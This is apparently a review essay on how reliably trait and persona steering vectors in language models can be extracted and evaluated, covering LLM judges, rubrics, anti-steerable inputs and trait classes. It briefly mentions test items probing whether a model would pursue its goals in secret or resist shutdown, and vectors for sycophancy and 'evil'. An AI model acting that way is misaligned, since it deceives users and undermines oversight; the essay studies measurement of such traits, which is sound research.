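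Venkatesh and Kurapath's measurement of the null space doesn't establish its size. They recorded activations for 200 prompts and found that these varied noticeably in only about 60 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and in 116 to 139 of the 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. If each prompt supplies one activation, 200 prompts can reveal at most 199 directions of variation, so at least 95% of Llama's dimensions would have shown no variation in any case. A direction along which activations vary little on ordinary text may also have a large effect when an experimenter steers along it. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify whether the directions with little variation are the ones with no effect.

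### The perturbation experiment

They also tested the claim by steering. For formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, they built a vector v from 50 pairs of prompts and applied it at each model's middle layer. They then added a random unit vector perpendicular to v and compared steering with and without this addition on 100 new prompts. Small pre-trained classifiers scored the text instead of an LLM judge.

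They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, a d below 0.2 is negligible. Over ten random perturbations, d averaged about 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, and the scores stayed close for coefficients up to 3. In a larger test with 50 perturbations per trait, the average d ranged from 0.08 to 0.29 and exceeded 0.2 in three of the ten combinations of trait and model.

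By this measure, the perturbed vectors steered almost as well as the originals. This doesn't show that the perturbations lay in the null space, because a random direction in thousands of dimensions has almost no component along formality. Adding one would barely change the formality score, even if it changed the text in other ways. A perturbation of length one would also be too small to matter if v is much longer than that.

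A second measurement suggests that the perturbations did change the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath made the perturbation the same length as v and measured how far the logits moved. For formality in Llama, v moved them by 119 units, and adding the perturbation moved them by another 64. Across all ten combinations, the perturbation moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as v had, whereas a vector in the null space would not have moved them.

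Venkatesh and Kurapath interpret these results as support for equivalence, because replacing v with a random vector moved the logits even further, by 137 units in the same example. But the replacement removes the effect of v and adds a new one. If the two effects are at right angles, Pythagoras' theorem gives a distance of √(119² + 64²), or about 135, close to the measured 137. A perturbation with an ordinary effect of its own would therefore be expected to produce these figures.

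They found a clearer exception when they repeated the comparison on several sets of prompts. For truthfulness and agreeableness, d reached about 0.7 on prompts like those used for extraction. They attribute this to noisier classifier scores for these traits, but noise increases the spread in d's denominator, so it should make d smaller.

The experiment that bears most directly on repeat extraction built two vectors from the same prompt pairs, one from the difference of means and the other from the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but d between their effects never exceeded about 0.25. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors pointed in broadly opposite directions and the scores differed by a d of 0.19. Because d here compares the two sets of steered responses with each other, a small value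 could mean that the vectors had the same effect or that neither had much effect. The second explanation is hard to ignore when the vectors point in broadly opposite directions.

### How much follows from non-identifiability

Even the approximate claim means that steering well is not enough to show that a vector is the model's representation of sycophancy, because (1, 0) and (1, 5) would steer equally well whichever one the model used. A researcher would need other evidence, such as how the model's own activations change when only sycophancy varies.

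The choice between equivalent vectors also matters when researchers use them to read activations. In the two-entry example, the activation (2, 10) extends 2 units along (1, 0) but about 10.2 units along (1, 5). Researchers could therefore flag different training examples as sycophantic depending on which vector they use, even if the two are interchangeable for steering.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument does not affect the claim that the vector steers, and they call the limitation "representational, not functional". Their argument also does not imply that a second extraction would give a different vector. They define equivalence by outputs alone, while extraction uses activations directly, and one set of responses has only one difference of means. If the activations for sycophantic responses differ from those for honest ones by (1, 0) on average, every extraction from many responses will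 return something close to (1, 0), even though (1, 5) would steer just as well. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that extra constraints, such as requiring sparse or independent directions, might recover a unique vector, but they did not test this.

### Changing the prompt writer and the format

Whether new materials give the same vector therefore has to be tested. Feng and colleagues changed the language model that writes the contrasting system prompts, then used the resulting vectors to steer the same Llama 3 model on PersonalityBench. Steering with vectors from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's prompts gave a mean score of 9.60. When three Qwen2.5 models wrote the prompts, the scores were 9.28, 9.05 and 8.93, from the largest model to the smallest. All four scores were above the 8.39 they report for a simple personality prompt without steering.

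The method evidently doesn't need a frontier model to write its prompts. But the steady decline suggests that the writer affects the vector, and the benchmark scores don't show how much the vector's direction changed. Each writer supplied only one set of prompts, so we can't tell how much of the 0.67-point range would appear between two sets by the same writer.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured both direction and effect. They extracted "evil" vectors from OLMo-3-7B in three formats: descriptions of the fictional Alex, dialogues in which he speaks next, and stories. Every pair of vectors had a cosine below 0.5. They then tested each vector on all three formats, where the unsteered model scored between 1 and 2 out of 100. The rise in the evil score was as follows:

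| Format used for extraction | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogues | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Stories | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |

All the vectors worked on the other formats, although the +3.7 was not statistically significant. The story vector worked better on dialogues than the dialogue vector did. These look like different directions with similar effects, which the null space could explain, but so could a shared component. A cosine just under 0.5 is far higher than unrelated directions would produce in a space this large, so the vectors have a good deal in common. If each vector were the sum of one shared direction and a part specific to its format, a cosine of 0.45 between two of them would mean that each has a cosine of √0.45, or about 0.67, with the shared direction, which would be enough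 to explain why they all steer.

If the formats share a direction, pooling them should cancel the parts specific to each format and leave a better vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the pooled vector raised the score by 12.4 points on average, compared with 12.8 for the description vector alone. This is only weak evidence against a shared direction, because more of the description pairs passed the filter (72%, against 28% for stories and 14% for dialogues), so descriptions may have dominated the pool.

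The vectors' effects differed more than their trait scores did. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had a language model sort the evil responses by motive. Harm as a means to an end was the most common with every vector, but the description vector produced more attacks by someone whose pride had been hurt, while the dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of an ideal and very little sadism. The description vector also made the text less coherent, with a score of 56 out of 100 compared with about 71 for the other two. Two vectors can have the same effect on a trait score and still make the model behave differently, so a claim that they are equivalent holds only for the measures tested.

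Format mattered more in Apertus-8B, another open model. The cosines were again below 0.5, but here the vector extracted in the same format as the test scored highest on each test. On stories, the story vector scored 21.3 and the dialogue vector 5.3.

### Changing the model's training stage or persona

If vectors extracted at different stages of training differ, the model itself may have changed, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the extraction method is unreliable. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from OLMo-3 at checkpoints (saved copies of the model) throughout pretraining, starting 0.22% of the way through. The cosine with the final vector was about 0.3 early on and rose steadily, with most of the change coming early. Neighbouring checkpoints also gave similar vectors. Measurements that were mostly noise would not change this smoothly.

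Some of the movement probably reflects a change in what the model writes when asked to be evil. Sadism became more common in the extraction responses as training went on, so later vectors were averaged from responses showing a somewhat different kind of evil. The early vectors could still steer the finished OLMo-3 chat model, though later ones tended to have larger effects. But in Apertus, "evil" vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the chat model. An old vector therefore isn't a safe substitute for a new one, even within one family of models.

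The persona a model plays during extraction can also change the vector. According to *The Assistant Axis*, models typically default to a helpful assistant identity that they acquire after pretraining, and researchers usually extract trait vectors in this setting. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that when the model played other characters, the vectors changed in ways that were consistent across traits and personas. These changes corresponded to differences in steered behaviour and in how well the vectors detected the trait.

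This correspondence suggests that the null space alone doesn't explain the differences, because vectors that differed only in directions without effect would all steer the same way. It also means that a sycophancy vector extracted from the default assistant may work less well once the model takes on a role, which is when a developer may most want to monitor it.

Some internal directions seem to hold across personas. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read activations) to predict which of two tasks a model would choose. They found a vector that tracked the model's preferences as these shifted across a range of prompts and situations. The result leaves open the possibility that some of the variation between trait vectors comes from extracting each one in a single setting, although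 a preference for a task isn't a personality trait, and a probe trained on choices differs from a difference of means. To check, a researcher could build one sycophancy vector from responses under many personas, then test it on a persona left out of the extraction and compare it with a vector made for that persona alone.

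## How much do the results depend on the language model that scores them?

A steering experiment can use an LLM judge to filter the responses that go into the vector, to help choose the layer and coefficient, and to rate the steered model's answers. Published results usually include only the final ratings, but a mistake in either earlier step changes the vector or the settings being tested.

### One judge in three roles

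Suppose a judge overrates flattery and overlooks quiet agreement. When prompted to be sycophantic, the model flatters the user in half of its responses and accepts the user's mistake without flattery in the other half. The judge scores the flattering responses about 80 and the others about 30, so a filter at 50 keeps only the flattery, and the difference of means becomes mostly a flattery vector. The experimenter then tries several layers and coefficients and keeps the combination with the highest sycophancy score, which is the one producing the most flattery. In the final test, the judge's scores show a large rise in sycophancy. The scores are consistent across all three stages, but they don't show that the model still corrects the user as often as before.

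Using a different judge at one of the stages might expose a judge's errors, but Subbiah and colleagues used the same judge for filtering and final scoring. Feng and colleagues also used one judge, GPT-4.1-mini, to compare layers and to measure the final effect, with held-out questions from the same set both times.

Filtering is probably the least worrying of the three roles. Moskvoretskii and colleagues obtained almost the same vectors when a second judge did the filtering, so biases specific to one judge evidently had little influence on the direction, though the two judges could share a bias.

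Choosing the best-scoring setting is more of a problem, because it inflates the reported effect even when the judge is unbiased. Every average contains some random error, and the setting with the highest average is likely to be one whose error is positive. If scores at one setting typically lie 20 points from their true mean, an average over five questions has a typical error of 20/√5, or about 9 points. The best of ten equally good settings with independent errors would then appear about 1.54 × 9, or 14 points, better than it is. Subbiah and colleagues ran a search of roughly this size. The inflation would be smaller in practice, since all the settings share the same questions and some really are better than others.

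This inflation is probably slight in Feng and colleagues' results. They compared only five layers, and the best one beat the next by 14.5 points on average, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 ways of controlling a model. They acknowledge "some optimism" in some of their results, because they chose each method's coefficient using the same English prompts they used for evaluation. Their main comparison avoids this problem by plotting the results for every coefficient.

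Testing the chosen setting on fresh questions removes the random part of the inflation but not the judge's bias. The flattery vector would score just as well on new questions, so finding its fault requires a different judge or another kind of measurement.

### What a rubric rewards

A trait-expression rubric measures how strongly a response shows the trait, so an exaggerated response can get the highest score. When Feng and colleagues ran PersonalityBench, for example, GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 by how strongly it reflected the trait, so an overacted display of anxiety could get a 5 as easily as a believable one.

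Some rubrics also reward a response for naming the trait. AxBench is a benchmark for steering models towards several hundred concepts, and Yang and colleagues reuse its rubric. The judge gives 0, 1 or 2 according to whether the concept is present, with instructions to disregard grammar and coherence. This makes sense for topics, because mentioning a topic is a way of expressing it, but less sense for personality traits. A response in which the model describes itself as organised would get a 2 for organisation, while a careful checklist that never uses the word might get a 0.

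An example in Feng and colleagues shows how close naming a feeling can be to expressing it. A food-truck owner who is supposed to feel overwhelmed is invited to join a local association. Without steering, he welcomes the invitation politely and mentions that he is in a bit of a crunch. With steering, he calls himself buried and swamped and lists his troubles with the generator and the health inspector. The steered reply sounds more overwhelmed, largely because he keeps saying that he is.

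AxBench compensates by combining the concept score C with two others on the same scale, I for whether the response addresses the instruction and F for fluency. It takes their harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The total is the harmonic mean of three scores, for concept, fluency and relevance. A response that scores 2 for the concept but 1 for each of the others gets 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2, and a zero on any of the three makes the total zero. This penalises incoherent caricature, but a fluent and relevant caricature still gets full marks. The same language model gives all three scores.

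It is also hard to tell which method is better when both score near the top of a scale, because a tie may mean only that both reached the ceiling. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) compared the best existing method with a new one that adjusts a model's attention weights instead of adding a vector. Across six models, every personality score for either method on PersonalityBench fell between 4.84 and 4.96 out of 5, while concept scores on AxBench ranged from 0.63 to 1.68 out of 2. The near-tie between steering and fine-tuning in Feng and colleagues also comes from PersonalityBench. Both methods scored about 9.6 out of 10, which is the sum of two 5-point scores for opposite poles of a trait.

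The choice of rubric and questions can change which traits seem easy to steer. Feng and colleagues steered responses with four coefficients from −1 to 2. On a 0–100 rubric, the responses averaged 45.9 for carelessness and 11.5 for self-interest. The same judge also scored 200 responses to questionnaire scenarios from 1 to 5, using the same coefficients, and self-interest averaged higher (2.35) than carelessness (2.15). Some of the resistance to self-interest that Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training may therefore come from the 0–100 rubric or the questions used with it.

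### How well do judges agree with people?

Those 200 responses come from the best check of a judge against human ratings in this literature. Feng and colleagues took five scenarios for each of the ten traits, generated a response at each of the four coefficients, and had three experts score the responses. The experts had PhDs in AI and sociology and a background in personality psychology, and they couldn't see the coefficients or one another's scores. GPT-4.1-mini's scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.88 to 0.94 across the traits, with a mean of 0.91. Claude Sonnet 4.5's correlation also averaged 0.91.

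This is good evidence that the judge can tell strong steering from weak steering. It is weaker evidence that the judge can tell which of two similarly steered responses shows more of the trait, because each trait's correlation pools all four coefficients. Suppose the average ratings at the four coefficients were 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, which gives a variance of 1.25 between coefficients. Suppose also that the ratings at each coefficient varied by about 0.35 of a point, a variance of 0.12, and that the judge and the experts didn't agree at all about which responses were higher within a coefficient. The pooled correlation would still be

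r = 1.25 / (1.25 + 0.12) ≈ 0.91

The judge and the experts probably agreed to some extent on responses steered with the same coefficient, but the pooled agreement figure can't show how much. The check also used the 1–5 rubric, so it doesn't directly validate the 0–100 scores in the main results.

The human check for AxBench gave a lower figure. According to Yang and colleagues, five participants each scored 30 steered texts from six methods. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.58, and theirs correlated with one another's at 0.57. The judge was therefore about as good as one more participant, which is a fair reason to use it, but at that level of agreement neither would be very reliable alone. The texts were about concepts rather than personality traits.

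Part of the gap between 0.58 and 0.91 comes from averaging. Feng and colleagues compared the judge with the mean of three experts, and a mean contains less random error than one person's score. If the 0.58 refers to single participants, the correlation with the mean of three would be

0.58 / √((1 + 2 × 0.57) / 3) ≈ 0.69

The rest of the gap may reflect the finer rating scale, the experts' training or the wide spread of steering strengths in the personality study.

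Jafari and colleagues had one annotator rate 50 outputs and found an intraclass correlation of about 0.70 with the language model judge. This statistic estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the outputs. With only one annotator, we can't tell whether two people would have agreed more closely. The study's benchmarks cover concepts and languages as well as personality, so the figure doesn't measure how well judges score personality alone.

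Two studies have compared judges on personality traits. Zeng and colleagues compared two judges on only three of their 53 traits. Feng and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the steered responses for all ten traits at four coefficients. The three judges' averages never differed by more than 3.4 points out of 100. The rise in trait scores is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one company's model, although the three models may have learned similar stereotypes of what an outgoing or nervous person sounds like.

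### Why averages can agree when single scores don't

Two judges can give the same average score while disagreeing about which responses show the trait. For example, one might score two responses 80 and 20, and the other might score them 20 and 80. Random disagreement like this cancels out over many responses. If each judge's errors were independent and typically 15 points, its average over 200 responses would be off by only about one point. Averaging doesn't remove an error that a judge makes every time, and if two judges share that error, their averages will be wrong by the same amount.

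Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, report both kinds of agreement for the same responses. They steered a small Llama model's answers to climate questions towards four values, such as social justice or scientific accuracy, so their results concern values and not personality. A judge saw a steered and an unsteered answer and chose the one that put more emphasis on a given value. The net effect is how often the judge preferred the steered answer on the intended value, minus how often it did so on the other three. Two judges, DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-4o, scored nine methods on 50 questions. Four of the nine were as follows, where the correction is an adjustment for overlap between the vectors:

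| Method | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, corrected | +15.25% | +15.42% |
| Difference of means, uncorrected | +4.00% | +3.75% |
| Classifier direction, uncorrected | +1.50% | +8.08% |
| Single pair of prompts, uncorrected | −1.67% | +3.67% |

The judges agreed closely on the best method, but they gave the same verdict (steered, unsteered or tie) on only 59.2% of the 7,200 single comparisons. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.39. Pan and colleagues also checked whether the judges mostly differed over what counts as a tie, using a statistic that gives more weight to opposite verdicts than to disagreements between a tie and a preference. Agreement was slightly lower by that measure, so many of the disagreements were direct contradictions.

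Pan and colleagues conclude that individual comparisons are close and that the noise averages out. This is true of their main result, which also held under a third and a fourth judge, but less true of the smaller effects. For example, the uncorrected classifier direction ranked eighth of the nine methods under DeepSeek-Chat and second under GPT-4o.

If a personality vector raises the average trait score by 40 points, random scoring error probably doesn't explain the rise, but it could explain a difference of a few points between two vectors. Claims about individual inputs need the most care. If an answer scores 10 points lower after steering, the vector may have moved the model the wrong way on that question, or the judge may have scored a similar answer differently. Scoring each answer several times, with more than one judge, would help distinguish these explanations.

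### Rewording the judge's instruction

The wording of the instruction can matter as much as the choice of judge. Pan and colleagues showed DeepSeek-Chat 50 pairs of answers, one from the corrected difference of means and the other from the uncorrected version. The judge chose the corrected method in 40% of pairs when asked which answer placed more emphasis on the value, 48% when asked which expressed it more strongly, and 66% when asked which prioritised it more. Most readers would take these three phrases as equivalent, yet a researcher could have reported that the correction makes the intended value weaker or stronger depending on which one they used.

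These percentages don't show which method is better, because Pan and colleagues selected the pairs to be balanced. In earlier comparisons, 20 pairs had favoured one method, 20 had favoured the other and 10 had favoured neither. Pan and colleagues also took the majority vote of three calls for each question and randomised the order of the answers, so a preference for the first answer can't easily explain the shift.

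Any two wordings of the question led to the same choice in only 46% to 60% of the pairs of answers. This isn't equivalent to the 59.2% agreement between DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-4o, although Pan and colleagues describe the two as similar. Those two judges could also answer "tie", and their kappa implies chance agreement of about 33%. The reworded questions always led to a choice between two answers, so chance agreement was higher, at 47% to 50%. The choice made under one wording therefore barely predicted the choice made under another on any single pair.

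This was a hard test, since the two methods have almost the same effect on the intended value and differ mainly in their effect on the others. A judge would surely be more consistent when comparing an unsteered answer with a strongly steered one. But many interesting questions about trait vectors concern small differences, such as whether one layer is better than another or whether removing a length component weakens the trait. The check also takes little work for personality researchers, who can keep the steered responses and score them again with a paraphrased rubric.

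### Agreement about a text and evidence of a disposition

Even if a judge agreed perfectly with human experts under every wording, this would show only that it reads responses as people do. It wouldn't show that the judge or the experts are measuring a disposition, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. They could all agree that a response sounds nervous without learning whether the model that wrote it tends to behave nervously in other situations.

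The experts in Feng and colleagues' study used the same 1–5 rubric as the language model judge. If exclamation marks and talk of parties count as extraversion under that rubric, careful experts and a careful judge will both give high scores to a response that has them. Their agreement is therefore better evidence that the scores are reliable than that they are valid.

How much this matters depends on what the vector is for. A developer who wants a chatbot to sound warm needs people to find its answers warm, so checking that the scoring model agrees with human raters is almost all the validation required. But if the goal is to make a model less sycophantic, the developer needs to know what it will do when a user is wrong, which ratings of its tone can't establish.

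### Measures that rely less on a judge

A forced-choice test does not need a language model to produce the final score. The steered model picks between fixed answers, one of which shows the trait, and a program counts the picks, as in the multiple-choice test of Ogasawara and colleagues. Someone still has to decide which answer shows the trait. A model may also choose the honest answer in a test but flatter the user in conversation.

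Pan and colleagues had their judge choose between two answers because scores for single answers barely reflected the changes in emphasis that steering produced. Comparing pairs can make a judge more sensitive, but the result still depends on the instruction, as the three wordings show.

Experimenters can also measure actions. Jafari and colleagues tested their method in the Dictator Game, where one player alone decides how to divide some money, and the Ultimatum Game, where the other player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. The size of an offer can be recorded without a rubric. They found that stronger steering effects in text tended to accompany stronger effects in these games and in a test of social behaviour, which is some evidence that text scores reflect more than wording. But their method isn't a trait vector, and an overall association can't validate the vector for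 any one trait. Actions also need interpretation, since a large offer could reflect generosity or familiarity with the game and its expected answer.

Human raters could be blinded more fully. Feng and colleagues hid the steering coefficient from their experts, but the experts knew which trait they were scoring. If raters scored every response on several traits without knowing which vector had produced it, their ratings could show whether a "sycophancy" vector makes responses sound sycophantic or just enthusiastic. Rating by hand takes a lot of work, though. Three experts rating 200 responses made 600 ratings to cover ten traits, so people can realistically check a sample of the judge's scores but not replace the judge in a search over layers and coefficients.

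Another approach is to score the model's activations instead of its text. PVNI (Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation), a method from January 2026, uses a persona vector as a ruler. One end of the ruler is the model's activation under prompts that ask for the trait, the other is its activation under prompts that ask for the opposite, and each end has a score. The method finds where the activation under a neutral prompt falls between them and interpolates:

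score = low + t × (high − low)

Here t is the fraction of the way from the low end to the high end. With end scores of 10 and 90, a neutral activation a quarter of the way along gets 30. Reading the activation requires no rubric, but a judge still assigns the two end scores that anchor the scale. If the judge gave 90 to a caricature at the high end that deserved only 70, the neutral score should have been 25.

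PVNI also can't check whether its own persona vector is valid, because a ruler built from a vector that mixes the trait with response length will measure both. It would be of even less use for judging the success of steering with that vector. Reading the activation along v immediately after adding αv gives

((h + αv) · v) / ‖v‖ = (h · v) / ‖v‖ + α‖v‖

The reading rises by α‖v‖ because of the addition itself, whether or not the model's behaviour changes.

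## Why does the same vector work on some inputs and traits and fail on others?

A trait vector can raise the average score while moving many individual answers the wrong way. Suppose an experimenter steers a model on 100 questions, and the trait becomes stronger by 1.0 on 65 of them and weaker by 0.6 on the other 35. The average change is

(65 × 1.0 − 35 × 0.6) / 100 = +0.44

The vector had the opposite of its intended effect on more than a third of the questions, but a paper that gave only the average would report a success. If the trait were honesty, a developer who used this vector would make the chatbot less honest in about one conversation in three. Averaging over traits hides similar differences, since the same procedure has large effects on some traits and almost none on others.

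### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) say their paper, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, was the first to study this variation input by input. They used 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them from a collection of tests written by a language model. The datasets cover personality traits such as openness and narcissism, as well as sycophancy, political and religious views, and attitudes to being shut down. One item asks whether the model would say that it can pursue its goals better in secret, with "No" as answer A and "Yes" as answer B.

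For each dataset, they took the difference of means between activations at the letter of the trait-showing answer and activations at the letter of the other answer. They then added the vector at the last token of new questions in two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, and measured how far each model leaned towards the trait:

m = logit(trait-showing answer) − logit(other answer)

They computed m at seven steering coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the steerability. For example, if m is 1.0 at a coefficient of −1, 2.0 at 0 and 3.0 at 1, the steerability is 1. An input with a negative slope is anti-steerable.

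Every dataset contained some anti-steerable inputs, and in many datasets they made up almost half. The slopes mostly clustered around one positive value when steering worked well, but often formed two clusters, one of them sometimes negative, when it worked badly.

Part of the cause was the answer format. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter marked the trait-showing answer, so the training data favoured neither A nor B. The vectors still worked better when that answer had a particular letter, which differed between datasets. They also tended to work better when that answer was "Yes". Models' known tendency to pick some letters too often can't explain this result, because it would shift m by the same amount with and without steering, leaving the slope unchanged.

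Such a preference could produce the two clusters. For example, suppose a vector raises m by 0.2 because of the trait, and also raises the logit of A relative to B by 0.5. Then m rises by 0.7 on items where A shows the trait and falls by 0.3 on items where B shows it. The average effect is still +0.2, but half the inputs are anti-steerable. Randomising the letters therefore removes the letter preference from the average but not from individual answers. The same applies to the multiple-choice test of Ogasawara and colleagues, which also randomised answer positions and reported overall percentages.

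These preferences explained much of the variation between inputs in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others, and Tan and colleagues suspect that there are other, similar biases. The choice of layer is probably not the cause, because when they searched the layers again for the worst datasets, the best layer was almost always the one they had already used.

Steerability also depended more on the dataset than on the model. The datasets' steerability rankings were similar for the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.77, despite the models' different sizes and training. Rankings also stayed fairly similar when an added instruction encouraged or discouraged the behaviour (0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), though steering was weaker on average. Vectors transferred somewhat worse between two prompts when the unsteered model behaved differently under them. This is awkward for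 developers, who usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

### When the training examples disagree

If steerability depends on the dataset, better training examples might improve it. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues tested this in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets from the same collection. They compared seven types of training prompt, which varied in whether they included the answer letter, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. For each prompt type and dataset, they built a vector from 250 training samples and tested it on 500 others, using the same plain prompt format for every test.

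All seven types raised m on average, and none was clearly best. Depending on the type, 29% to 43% of test samples moved the wrong way. This share varied much more between datasets, from 3% to 50%. The seven types also gave different directions, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, so here too, dissimilar vectors had similar average effects.

Better predictors of success came from the training activations. Each training pair gives its own difference between a trait-showing and a contrasting activation, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Braun and colleagues measured how closely the individual differences pointed in the direction of their average. Take two invented datasets with two pairs each:

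| Dataset | Difference 1 | Difference 2 | Average | Cosine of each difference with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 0.95 |
| Inconsistent | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | (1, 0) | 0.32 |

All four differences have the same length. Their average describes both pairs well in the consistent dataset, but in the inconsistent one the differences mostly cancel out, leaving a short vector that describes neither pair. Datasets with higher agreement among their differences had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

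The other predictor is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector. Braun and colleagues set the average of the trait-showing group at +1 and the average of the other group at −1, then divide the distance between them by the typical spread within a group to get d′. If the values are bell-shaped, a spread of 0.5 gives a d′ of 4 and puts about 2% of each group on the wrong side of zero, while a spread of 2 gives a d′ of 1 and puts about 31% there. The vector moves activations from one average towards the other, so when the groups overlap heavily, the averages don't indicate much about where any one input lies. A higher d′ was also associated with larger effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

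*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that extends this work, gives a reason for caution about persona vectors. When the training prompts included an instruction, the differences between positive and negative prompts were very consistent. For most datasets, a vector from only ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from all the pairs. Yet these vectors steered no better than those from other prompts. This is probably because all the positive prompts encouraged the behaviour in a similar way and all the negative prompts discouraged it in a similar way, so the instruction would make the differences consistent even if they did not consistently capture the behaviour.

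Persona vectors also come from opposed instructions, so high agreement among their training responses, or between repeated extractions, is weak evidence that they will work on most inputs. Agreement seems more informative for comparing datasets that share a prompt format than for comparing formats.

Braun also asks whether other directions separate the groups better than the difference of means. Two standard linear classifiers separated them with little or no overlap, even for datasets where steering worked badly. However, Braun fitted each classifier to 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each and plotted the same activations. With fewer points than dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. The separation therefore doesn't show that the model represents these behaviours clearly or that the difference of means misses them.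 Braun would need to test the classifiers on new activations to show that a better direction exists.

### From multiple choice to conversation

These results concern a single choice between two tokens, whereas personality steering usually involves adding a vector throughout a long answer, which a judge then scores. The preference for A or B has no direct counterpart in free text, but other features of a question could have a similar influence. For instance, an extraversion vector might work well on questions about parties and badly on questions about tax if the positive responses used to build it were all about social life.

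The figure of 29% to 43% also includes every reversal, however small. If steering lowers m from 3.0 to 2.6, the probability that the model picks the trait-showing answer over the other falls from about 95% to 93%, so its answer will rarely change. The share of answers that changed for the worse can therefore be smaller than the share of inputs that moved the wrong way.

Reversals are harder to count in free text because the scores are noisy. The logits for a given prompt are the same on every run, but sampled answers differ between runs, and the judge makes errors in scoring them. Suppose a vector raises the average trait score by 10 points on every question, and the scores of individual answers to a question have a standard deviation of 15 points. The difference between one steered and one unsteered answer then has a standard deviation of about 21 points (15 × √2). Comparing one answer of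 each kind would show the score falling on about 32% of questions, even though no question was anti-steerable. With ten answers of each kind per question, the figure would be about 7%.

Personality studies seldom provide the data for such a count. Zeng and colleagues, for example, kept per-prompt scores for only 22 of their 53 traits. The multiple-choice findings give good reason to expect persona vectors to have uneven effects, but they don't establish how common reversals are.

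### Traits the model already shows

Traits differ in how much room they leave for steering. Zeng and colleagues' steerable traits start below 70 and gain at least 10 points. The remaining traits fall into two classes, again based on the unsteered score and the gain from the strongest steering (a coefficient of 2.5), both averaged over the layers tested:

- A natural trait scores at least 70 without steering and gains no more than 10 points.
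- An intractable trait scores below 70 and gains no more than 10 points, or the model never produces usable examples of it.

The traits came from four domains, which were the conduct of a therapist, general personality and style, teaching young children, and carrying out tasks as an agent. The classes were distributed very unevenly:

| Domain | Model | Steerable | Natural | Intractable | Mean gain |
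|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist (17) | Qwen3-8B | 10 | 6 | 1 | 18.4 |
| | gpt-oss-20b | 10 | 6 | 1 | 11.6 |
| General (19) | Qwen3-8B | 16 | 3 | 0 | 21.4 |
| | gpt-oss-20b | 7 | 7 | 4 | 11.3 |
| Teaching (8) | Qwen3-8B | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8.1 |
| | gpt-oss-20b | 1 | 7 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Agent (9) | Qwen3-8B | 0 | 9 | 0 | 3.8 |
| | gpt-oss-20b | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2.4 |

The results for gpt-oss-20b cover 18 general traits because the standard procedure produced no vector for "evil". Safety training probably explains some of the other failures, since a model trained to avoid a behaviour may also be harder to steer towards it.

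The natural traits are mostly ones that developers train for. All nine agent traits, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. A psychologist who hadn't seen the steering results judged seven of the therapist traits desirable, including all six that were natural in both models. None of the ten undesirable traits was natural in either model. The desirability judgments came from one expert, but the pattern supports the view that steering mainly brings out behaviour that training has discouraged or left alone.

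For many natural traits, a small gain may be a ceiling effect. A trait that scores 95 without steering can gain at most 5 points on a 100-point scale, however well its vector works. Zeng and colleagues mention this limit but don't test how much of the pattern it explains. It can't fully explain small gains for natural traits that start between 70 and 90, because those traits have room to gain more than 10 points.

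Subtracting the vector would show whether it works, because a trait that starts near the maximum score can still fall. For example, Feng and colleagues' vectors for "dependable" and "calm" did almost nothing when added but clearly lowered the scores when subtracted. Zeng and colleagues tested only positive coefficients, so their "natural" label shows that a trait is already present, but not whether its vector controls it.

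Averaging over layers can also hide a working vector. Zeng and colleagues usually tested five layers, so a vector that added 40 points at one layer and nothing at the other four would have a mean gain of 8, too low for the trait to count as steerable. This is plausible because the effect of Feng and colleagues' carelessness vector varied sharply between layers. The counts of steerable traits reflect how widely each trait responds across layers, so a developer who can choose the best layer may be able to steer more traits than were counted.

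The exact cut-offs matter less. Moving the 70-point cut-off to 65 or 75 changed no labels, and moving the 10-point cut-off to 5 or 15 changed at most ten per model. Zeng and colleagues also predicted the labels without steering, mainly from the unsteered score, and were right for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. Predicting labels this way would save a lot of computing time, but much of the agreement follows from how the labels are defined, which also uses the unsteered score.

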